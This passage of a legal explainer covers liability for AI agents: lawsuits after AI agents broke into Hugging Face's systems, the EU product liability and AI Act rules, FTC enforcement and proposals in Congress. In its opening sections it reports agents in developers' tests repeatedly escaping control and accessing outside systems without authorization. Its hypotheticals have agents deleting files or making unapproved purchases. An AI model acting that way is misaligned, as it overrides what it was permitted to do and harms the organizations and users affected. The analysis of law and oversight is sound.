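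LASST first has to show that it is allowed to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. LASST says it diverted work and resources to respond to the incident. The Supreme Court of California accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count, so LASST will need records of other work.

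Intent is the second obstacle for LASST, at least in its CDAFA claim, which requires a knowing violation. Its separate unfairness claim may survive without proof of intent. Even if LASST wins, an order against "knowingly" accessing computers might not prevent another accident, because OpenAI could say that it did not know about that one either. An order that required isolation and continuous monitoring would be easier to enforce. Liu reports that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

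On 12 November, a nonprofit coalition of Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the Unfair Competition Law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and no realistic plan to prevent harm. Besides the Hugging Face incident, the plaintiffs list an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and the bypassing of a paywall around Georgia's vote counts.

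The plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. Anthropic, for example, told investors in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements make it hard to argue that serious harm was unforeseeable, but they are less useful for showing what a particular company should have done differently in July.

Each nonprofit will have to show that it lost money or property itself, and fear of a future catastrophe does not count. The plaintiffs must also connect each company to conduct that a court can prohibit. The incidents they put first involve models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google, Meta and SpaceX will probably argue that they should not be held liable for other companies' tests. A broader theory would make it easier for the defendants to argue that legislators should decide the matter.

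California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that companies have a responsibility to develop AI models safely and transparently, and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled. He also accuses OpenAI of withholding information about other incidents from his investigators. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the filing but includes no response from OpenAI.

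Unlike the nonprofits, the attorney general can sue without having lost money, and can also seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted only 80 losses of control as violations, the maximum would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements, which might include OpenAI's assurances about its testing. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties based on the number of deceptive communications about pelvic mesh.

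A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as polluting a river or blocking a road. Under California law, it must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. The attorney general can ask a court to order its removal, called abatement. A private plaintiff must show a special injury of its own, which may explain why the nonprofits rely on the Unfair Competition Law.

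A nuisance claim also does not require proof that anyone intended a break-in, although what the defendant knew can still matter. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous, without requiring proof that they intended to poison any child. By analogy, California would need to show that OpenAI knew its tests were dangerous, but not that anyone there wanted Hugging Face breached. The 80 losses of control would be good evidence of that knowledge.

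Interference with a public right is harder to show. The agents attacked particular organizations, and OpenAI can argue that a break-in at one company is a private wrong. California answers that nearly anything connected to the internet could be at risk next time. Courts can act against a threatened nuisance, but they will want evidence that the threat is real and continuing, so OpenAI would point to whatever it has changed since July. Judges have also worried that nuisance could expand to cover the rest of tort law, which was one reason Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021.

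On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further, according to Lotz. Like this request, his June complaint against the company, which concerned ChatGPT and consumers, alleged a public nuisance. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* called that approach unusual.

Courts usually grant a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. They also try to match the order to the harm. If the danger comes from testing agents with an internet connection, a judge could require OpenAI to run the tests offline. An order to stop all development would also halt work on better containment, and Florida would have to explain why a narrower order would not protect its residents.

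## European Union rules on defective software and AI

European Union lawmakers have settled some questions that American courts are still arguing over, including whether software is a product and whether people can claim for deleted files. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took reasonable care. But it covers only certain kinds of loss, and leaves out several that agents often cause.

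Each of the 27 member states must write the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) into national law, a step called transposition. Article 3 generally forbids them to make their versions stricter or more lenient. The directive's numbered recitals give the lawmakers' reasons. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a right on its own.

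### When the new rules start

The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", so neither it nor the 1985 law, which continues to cover products released before 9 December, would have covered products released on that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date, and the correction appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 7 May 2026.

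States have until 9 December to write the Directive into national law. Germany's new law takes effect that day and covers apps, software and AI systems, as Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. It will be possible to reliably count how many of the other 26 states met the deadline only after it passes and they have notified the European Commission. If a state is late, victims there generally cannot rely on the Directive itself to sue a company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and victims may be able to claim compensation from the state.

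OpenAI first offered Dots in the European Economic Area on 2 December, a week before the new rules start, so it could argue that the 1985 law governs Dots. That law does not mention software or data, which would make a claim harder. A customer who subscribes in January could reply that each new subscription is a new supply and so falls under the new rules.

A later update could also bring Dots under the new rules. Under recital 40, an update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release on the day it happens. Unless a safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. Giving Dots control of door locks might qualify, but redesigning a menu would not.

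### Software as a product

Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. Under Recital 13, this applies whether the software is on the customer's device, in the cloud or available by subscription. A provider therefore could not argue, as it might in the United States, that Dana's agent is a service because she pays for it monthly. Free agents are also covered if a company supplies them as part of its business.

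The Directive does not cover free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If volunteers publish a language model and a startup builds a commercial agent on it, the startup can be liable for a defect in the model, but the volunteers cannot.

Information is not a product, so a chatbot's bad advice is still hard to bring under these rules. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the 1985 law in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and the court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. Agents fit the new rules better because the recital refers to software "causing damage through its execution", as a delete command does when it erases a folder.

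Several companies can be liable for the same agent:

- The provider counts as the manufacturer if it developed the agent or put its own name on it.
- The model developer is liable as the maker of a component if its model was defective and made the agent defective.
- A business that substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer too.
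- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU.

Under Article 12, each liable company can be required to pay the full amount, even if another contributed more. The events firm that only uses an agent is usually not one of these companies, so a claim against it would depend on national law.

### What people are entitled to expect

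Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, so neither Dana's optimism nor a provider's low opinion of its software settles the issue. Unlike in many American states, claimants don't have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, but evidence of one will still help. In a 2009 case about airbags that inflated without a collision, Germany's highest civil court considered whether a safer design had been possible and reasonable.

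Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its foreseeable use and its interaction with other products. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, and the European Union's example is a machine operator who stops concentrating. By analogy, a provider should expect users to approve some of an agent's requests without reading them.

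According to recital 31, a company cannot make an otherwise defective product safe by adding a warning, or avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A notice that the agent "may delete shared files" would therefore not excuse a provider for leaving out a trash folder if the public is entitled to expect one.

Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior is also liable if that behavior causes harm, even if nobody could have predicted it. California similarly bans defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but under the EU rules a manufacturer also has no general defense that it was careful.

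Under Article 7(3), a provider's product is not defective merely because a better one exists or because an update later improved it. For example, if a rival's agent starts keeping deleted files in a trash folder for 30 days, agents without that feature do not become defective for that reason alone. A claimant would have to show that the public was entitled to that protection at the relevant time, perhaps because ordinary storage software had offered it for years.

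### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 9 requires the provider to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. Dana could submit her instruction and the storage company's record of the deletion, then request the agent's command log. According to recital 42, a provider may have to create a document from its existing data, such as a table of similar deletions.

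The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. American litigants already get broad access to each other's documents, but many European countries have been much more restrictive, so this change matters more there.

Article 10 also allows courts to presume a defect or a causal link:

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
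|---|---|
| The provider failed to disclose evidence as required | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

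The provider can rebut any of these presumptions. The lawmakers give an exploding glass bottle as their example of an obvious malfunction. An agent that erases a whole account when asked to rename 12 pictures would probably qualify. It is less clear whether deleting one neglected folder during a clean-up would, because the task requires judgment and the provider could argue that the agent misjudged what to delete.

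The presumption for excessively difficult cases will probably be the most useful one for claimants in AI cases. Under recital 48, a claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or how its features make causation hard to prove. She only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. This greatly lowers the burden of proof in countries where a judge must normally be almost certain of a fact, but it would matter less under the American standard of "more likely than not".

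### Defenses and responsibility for updates

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The test uses the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the company knew, so the defense would not excuse ignorance of prompt injection. Article 18 lets member states keep existing rules that deny this defense, or deny it for particular types of product if they can justify doing so.

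A model developer has its own defense if the design of the finished agent caused the defect. The developer could use it if, for example, a startup gave a sound model a delete tool with no confirmation step. Obeying the law is a much narrower defense, because the manufacturer must show that a legal requirement caused the defect.

An attacker's involvement does not reduce the provider's liability under Article 13. If an extortionist's planted text exploits a defect in the agent, the provider still owes the victim the full amount, but can try to recover some of it from the extortionist. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the award. Dana's vague instruction could reduce her award, but not an outsider's unless the outsider was legally responsible for her.

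The provider also cannot use its terms of service to limit its liability under the Directive. Article 15 would override damages limits like those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms.

Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. Article 11(2) removes this defense when the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so a provider normally keeps control of an agent that runs on its own servers.

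Suppose an update in November removes the confirmation step for shared folders, or researchers publish an attack in March that the provider has not fixed by June. In either case, the provider is responsible for the agent as it was when the damage occurred. The Directive creates no separate duty to issue updates, but a provider that leaves a known weakness open may have to pay for the resulting damage. If Dana has to install an update herself and ignores it, that can reduce her claim. A provider that updates its own servers can rarely use this argument.

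### Four mishaps

The Directive entitles only natural persons (human beings, not companies) to compensation, and only for the types of damage listed in Article 6. The following examples assume that the agent is defective and came onto the market after 8 December 2026.

| What the agent does | Loss covered? | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Closes a connected garage door on a courier's hand | Yes | Article 6(1)(a) |
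| Erases a family's photographs | Yes, if nobody used them for work | Article 6(1)(c) |
| Erases a company's database | No | Articles 5(1) and 6(1)(c) |
| Buys the wrong flight | No | Article 6(1), explained in recital 24 |

Outsiders like the courier can also sue. He can claim for medical treatment and lost wages, and for pain if national law allows it. The maker of the garage door may also be liable if the door's own safety sensor failed. But it would not be liable for the agent merely because it let other companies' software connect to the door.

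The family can claim the cost of recovering its photographs, such as €900 for a specialist. If a free backup exists, the family may have no material loss. If the photographs can't be recovered, most of their value is sentimental, and compensation for that depends on national law. German law, for example, generally compensates non-material harm only in the cases a statute specifies, such as bodily injury.

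Recital 22 of the Directive excludes data that someone also uses for work, even occasionally, because lawmakers feared too many lawsuits. The rule for physical property, by contrast, excludes only things people use exclusively for work. If an agent ruined a laptop that Luis used for both family and business, he could claim for the laptop but not for files he used for both. The new European rule on deleted data would therefore not help him in the main example, where the lost files are his edited pictures of a client's wedding, though it would help if the folder held his children's birthday pictures.

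The company with the lost database could not claim under the Directive, because it is not a natural person and its data are professional. A self-employed consultant is a natural person, but could not claim for the loss of professional data either. Both would have to rely on contract or national fault-based law, which the Directive leaves in place. Article 15 would not protect them in those claims, so the provider's limit on damages might apply. PocketOS would have been in this position if it had been a European company.

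Suppose Dana's agent buys a €380 ticket for the wrong weekend. Her loss is purely economic, and EU product liability law excludes such losses, much as the American economic loss rule does. The usual 14-day right to cancel an online purchase does not cover passenger transport. She could argue that the agent failed to match its contract under Directive (EU) 2019/770, which covers digital services for consumers. The directive can give her a repair, a price reduction or an end to the subscription, but national law determines whether she gets back the €380.

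A person can claim for financial loss, however, if it results from a protected kind of harm. For example, if the courier's injury put him in the hospital and made him miss his own €380 flight, he could claim for the ticket.

### AI Act duties for high-risk agents

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, aims to prevent harm rather than compensate for it, and it applies directly in member states without national legislation. Its strictest duties concern high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of how they are used, and National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples from Annex III of the Act. Others are high-risk because they are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products.

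Several duties for these systems closely resemble the safeguards in agent lawsuits:

- Human oversight. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, providers must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it during use. Those people must be able to override it or stop it, and the design must take account of their tendency to trust it too much.
- Instructions for use. Article 13 requires providers to explain the system's purpose, its limits, known risks and how to supervise it.
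- Robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 requires resistance to errors and to attackers who try to manipulate the system.
- Logging. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. Providers and deployers generally have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which would solve the problem of a log that disappears after 30 days.

Deployers of high-risk AI systems must also follow the systems' instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024). An events firm that let an agent reject job applicants could not meet the oversight requirement by assigning an intern who had no authority to reverse the agent's decisions.

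### Why most personal agents fall outside the high-risk class

Whether an AI agent is high-risk under the AI Act depends mainly on the purpose its provider intends, so an agent that tidies files, answers email and books flights is not high-risk just because it acts on its own. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also narrows the definition of a safety component. Under recital 7, systems meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience do not have a safety function. But the definition still includes components whose failure endangers people or property, so an agent described as a convenience could still be a safety component.

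A new use can make the same agent high-risk. If the events firm sets up a general agent to rank job applicants, Article 25 can make the firm the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, which may clarify which systems count as high-risk.

Providers of agents outside the class still have transparency duties under Article 50. If Dana's agent negotiates with a florist by email, its provider must design it so that the florist learns she is dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that software can detect, with some exceptions. Neither duty requires a trash folder or a confirmation step.

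The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Transparency under Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking output, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products and safety components under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

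A high-risk system already on the market when its compliance date arrives generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. This exception is generous for a machine that stays the same for ten years, but agent providers may soon lose it because agents change so often.

The amendments also affect who supervises agents. If one company or group supplies both the agent and the general-purpose model it runs on, as OpenAI does with Dots, the Commission's AI Office generally has exclusive authority over the agent's compliance. If a startup rents its model from an unrelated company, a national authority normally supervises the startup. The AI Office can impose fines, but the fines go to the EU's budget rather than to victims.

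### Using a broken safety rule to prove a defect

The AI Act can still help a victim through the Product Liability Directive. Suppose in 2029 an agent controls the pressure in a city's heating network and qualifies as a high-risk safety component. A pipe bursts and scalds a resident, who finds that the agent did not keep the logs the AI Act requires. Recital 46 of the directive mentions missing logging equipment as a breach that leads to a presumption of defect. The court would presume the agent was defective, and it could also presume that the defect caused the burns if such burns are typical of the defect. The provider could answer with evidence that the pipe was corroded and would have burst anyway.

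Breaking a rule helps prove a defect only if the rule is mandatory and aims to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A provider that failed to tell the florist she was dealing with an AI would break Article 50, but that would not help Dana prove that the agent's delete tool was defective. Claimants also cannot use a high-risk duty to prove a defect before that duty applies.

The Directive and the AI Act overlap only in part. Many uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk involve decisions about jobs, loans or education, where the likely harm is discrimination or lost income. The Directive covers these harms only when they result from damage listed in Article 6. Personal agents can destroy family photographs, a loss the Directive covers, but the AI Act's duties on logging and oversight mostly do not apply to them.

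The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU regulation, may fill part of this gap. It sets security requirements for many products with digital elements, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. It could cover a coding agent or browser that people install, even if the product is not high-risk. If such a product lacked a required protection and an attacker used that weakness to erase a family's files, the family could argue for the same presumption of defect.

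### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive to help people suing under national fault-based rules. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have eased the burden of proof, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation under certain conditions. It could have helped companies and people claiming for lost professional data, whom the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover.

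In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would drop the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "No foreseeable agreement" (IAPP, *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). It formally withdrew the proposal in October, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In December, the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted overwhelmingly against challenging the withdrawal in court. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, attributes the result to solid opposition from the center-right and to progressives who did not want to weaken their position in another lawsuit.

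The issue came up again after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026. In a debate on 22 October, Socialist and Green members of Parliament called for new liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger, whom everyone would expect to pay, and asked for a law that also covers testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

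Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, argued that fines can punish a company without compensating anyone, and that victims still have trouble proving fault and causation when an AI system acts on its own. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes his interview and the debate.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right MEP, said the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. She accused the Greens and Socialists of demanding more regulation while European developers fall behind American and Chinese competitors. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments were very reluctant. He added that the AI Act and the revised product liability rules already cover some aspects of liability. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy,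 repeatedly said at a Dublin summit the week before that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

The split only partly follows party lines. Axel Voss, a German conservative, told IAPP that critics of the withdrawn proposal had missed its purpose, because it would have applied after harm occurred, whereas the AI Act is meant to prevent harm. In the October debate, he included liability requirements in his proposal for international inspections of AI.

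Benifei and Voss have the better argument on compensation, since the AI Act gives an injured person no general right to damages. Kokalari's concern about competitiveness is a reason to keep a liability law simple, but it does not address the loss to a company whose database an agent has erased. The old proposal would have closed only part of the gap. Courts could have ordered disclosure only for high-risk systems, and the presumption of causation would generally have applied to other AI only if a court found causation excessively difficult to prove. Claimants would still have had to establish fault, and a buyer whose agent booked the wrong flight would still have needed a national law that compensates pure economic loss.

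Van Sparrentak's demand to include testing would cover cases that neither the old proposal nor the current rules handle well. Under Article 11 of the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it neither marketed the product nor put it into service. A developer could use this defense for an experimental model that escaped from a test outside the EU. If the test took place inside the EU, a claimant could argue that the developer had put the model into service by using it in its business. A company in Hugging Face's position still could not claim under the Directive, so a new law on testing would have to protect businesses as well as individuals.

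## What regulators and legislators outside the European Union expect

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so no federal statute requires an agent to have a confirmation step or a trash folder. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, a much older and broader rule that prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Most of what the federal government has added for AI agents is company promises and bills that Congress has not passed.

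### Unfair and deceptive practices

To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must establish three elements:

- The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC has won a case about something close to a missing confirmation step. Children playing games on Amazon's devices could buy virtual items with their parents' money, and at first Amazon did not ask for a password. In *FTC v. Amazon* (2016), a federal judge in Seattle held that billing the parents without their informed consent was unfair. Many small charges added up to a substantial injury, and parents could not reasonably avoid charges they did not know were possible. Refunds did not cure the problem, because people had to spend time finding the charges and getting their money back.

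An agent that buys things its user never approved would fit this reasoning well. The FTC could also argue that it is unfair for an agent to permanently delete shared files without asking. The third element of the unfairness test would then involve much the same comparison of costs and benefits as Learned Hand's formula.

A criminal's involvement does not necessarily defeat an unfairness claim. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), the FTC alleged that a hotel company's poor security had let hackers steal payment details from more than 619,000 customers. A federal appeals court allowed the case to continue even though the company was also a victim. A provider that left out an injection filter could face the same argument.

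Deception also has three elements, which the FTC set out in a 1983 policy statement. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers, it must be misleading from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what people choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A false promise that an agent always asks before spending money would probably count as deception.

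The FTC's powers are limited. Dana and Luis cannot sue under Section 5, although many state consumer laws let individuals bring similar claims. The agency generally cannot obtain civil penalties for a first violation of Section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its fastest way to get refunds for consumers. Its orders must also be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to have a reasonable data-security program, because it did not specify what the laboratory had to do or stop doing. An order to "make agents safe" would have the same flaw, but an order to make agents get approval before deleting shared files probably would not.

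### Andrew Ferguson's position

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, earlier argued for a narrow reading of its power over AI companies. In 2024 the FTC reached a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented. As Zweifel-Keegan summarizes it in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial and unavoidable injury, and that punishing the maker of a multipurpose tool because other people could use it to deceive would chill innovation. By the end of 2025, the FTC under Ferguson had canceled the Rytr order.

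The FTC chairman sounded much tougher on 25 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a Reuters event in Austin, he criticized companies for describing agents as if they were people, which he saw as an attempt to avoid liability for outcomes the companies had caused. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) describes his message as a warning that human operators are accountable.

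Ferguson's views on the Rytr case and on developer liability are largely compatible. Any fake reviews would have been posted by Rytr's customers, not by Rytr, and Ferguson thought the FTC had not proved an injury. OpenAI ran its own agents, and they entered a real company's systems. According to Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, Ferguson suggested liability for developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks.

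That is a narrower claim than the title of Zweifel-Keegan's article implies. When Dana tells her agent to tidy up, she is the one using the tool, so Ferguson's comparison applies first to her. To hold the provider liable, the FTC would need to show that the provider's own design was unfair, as it did with Amazon's purchase screens. Ferguson's Rytr dissent would not rule out such a case if the FTC proved that the design injured people.

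Zweifel-Keegan also thinks that Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" creates a de facto federal standard. Under that standard, companies would need unalterable logs of who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. A speech cannot impose that duty, but a company that expects an FTC investigation has good reason to keep such logs.

Ferguson does not want new legislation yet. He first wants to find out whether product liability and consumer-protection law are adequate. He also warned against listening only to established companies about how to regulate them. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions, which would let them agree on limits to AI development.

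### The FTC investigation

On 30 September 2026, a senior FTC official said the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers over potential dangers to consumers. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation had begun earlier in the year. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used the evaluation nonprofit METR to investigate their security incidents. The official said Ferguson had concerns about the companies even before the Hugging Face break-in.

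The FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Curi's source said that outside AI organizations would receive demands later, and that the FTC planned to compel top executives to testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed both subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

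The listed documents could support both of the FTC's legal theories, since records of safeguards could help prove unfairness and comparing them with the marketing could expose deception. Unfairness may be hard to prove for the test incidents, because the FTC would have to identify a substantial injury to consumers, and the agents broke into organizations. A deception case could instead concern what a company told its customers about its safety practices. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. If it sues, its evidence could also help private plaintiffs show what a provider knew and when.

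In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The FTC's concern is undisclosed changes, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026). A visible confirmation step seems unlikely to mislead anyone, so the proposal gives providers little excuse for leaving one out.

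### The White House commitments

The day before the FTC official spoke, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable AI systems:

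1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives the reports.

The clause closest to agent liability commits the companies to ensuring that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", words also quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The four layers do not include making deletions reversible or asking before making payments. A startup that builds an agent on a rented model is not a signatory.

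Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) criticizes it for leaving policing to the companies. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate. His colleague Robin Jia was skeptical of relying so much on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that reducing the risks requires "robust legal liability", regulation and a change to the race between developers.

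Zweifel-Keegan says the FTC can enforce such commitments. It would probably allege deception, since a company that publicly promises an outside audit and never arranges one has made a false statement. The FTC would still have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. It would also have trouble enforcing the vaguer wording, because a company can call almost any controls "robust".

The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into laws "over time". California already has such a law. Since 1 January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law focuses on catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so a provider could delete Luis's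 folder without violating it.

In October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, announced what Curi calls an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately. Such an announcement binds a private company only if a statute or contract makes it binding.

### Proposals in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers. As introduced, the bill would make a developer liable for:

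- failing to use reasonable care in design, which the plaintiff would generally prove with a reasonable alternative design;
- failing to use reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings;
- breaking an express warranty;
- releasing a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition.

Under the bill, a deployer could take on a developer's liability by substantially changing the system or intentionally misusing it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability.

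This would help Luis because the provider could no longer argue that its agent is a service, and because the bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, which might let him avoid the economic loss rule. He would still have to prove a defect.

Critics of a federal claim can point out that state courts are already adapting product liability law to software, and that a second set of rules would add litigation costs that small developers can least afford. This objection is somewhat persuasive in the case of Sewell Setzer's mother, whose claims survived under Florida law. It is less persuasive in Luis's case, because state courts will not help him if they decide that a deleted folder is pure economic loss.

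At a hearing on 30 September 2026, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability when someone misuses an advanced AI model. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that they wanted it to apply to both the companies that make these models and the people who use them. The senators argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Statements at a hearing have no legal force, and drafting a bill will be difficult.

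A criminal law has to specify a state of mind. If it requires intent to break in, it will not cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face, for the reasons Paul Ohm gave at the same hearing. If ordinary carelessness is enough, an engineer could face prosecution for a faulty test setting. Recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk, would be a more defensible middle standard. It might apply to managers who continued testing after repeated escapes but not to a programmer who made one mistake. Including users would also put people like Dana at greater legal risk, since they may not understand the permissions they grant.

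The SAFE AI Act is at an even earlier stage than the AI LEAD Act. It is a discussion draft, which its sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill, and one Republican supports it. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

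Because of the word "unintended", victims would not have to prove intent, which hacking law requires. The reference to third parties fits outsiders such as Luis, but customers such as Dana would have to rely on other law. Much would depend on how the final text treats fault and financial loss. If developers were liable even after taking reasonable care, victims would avoid most of the argument about alternative designs.

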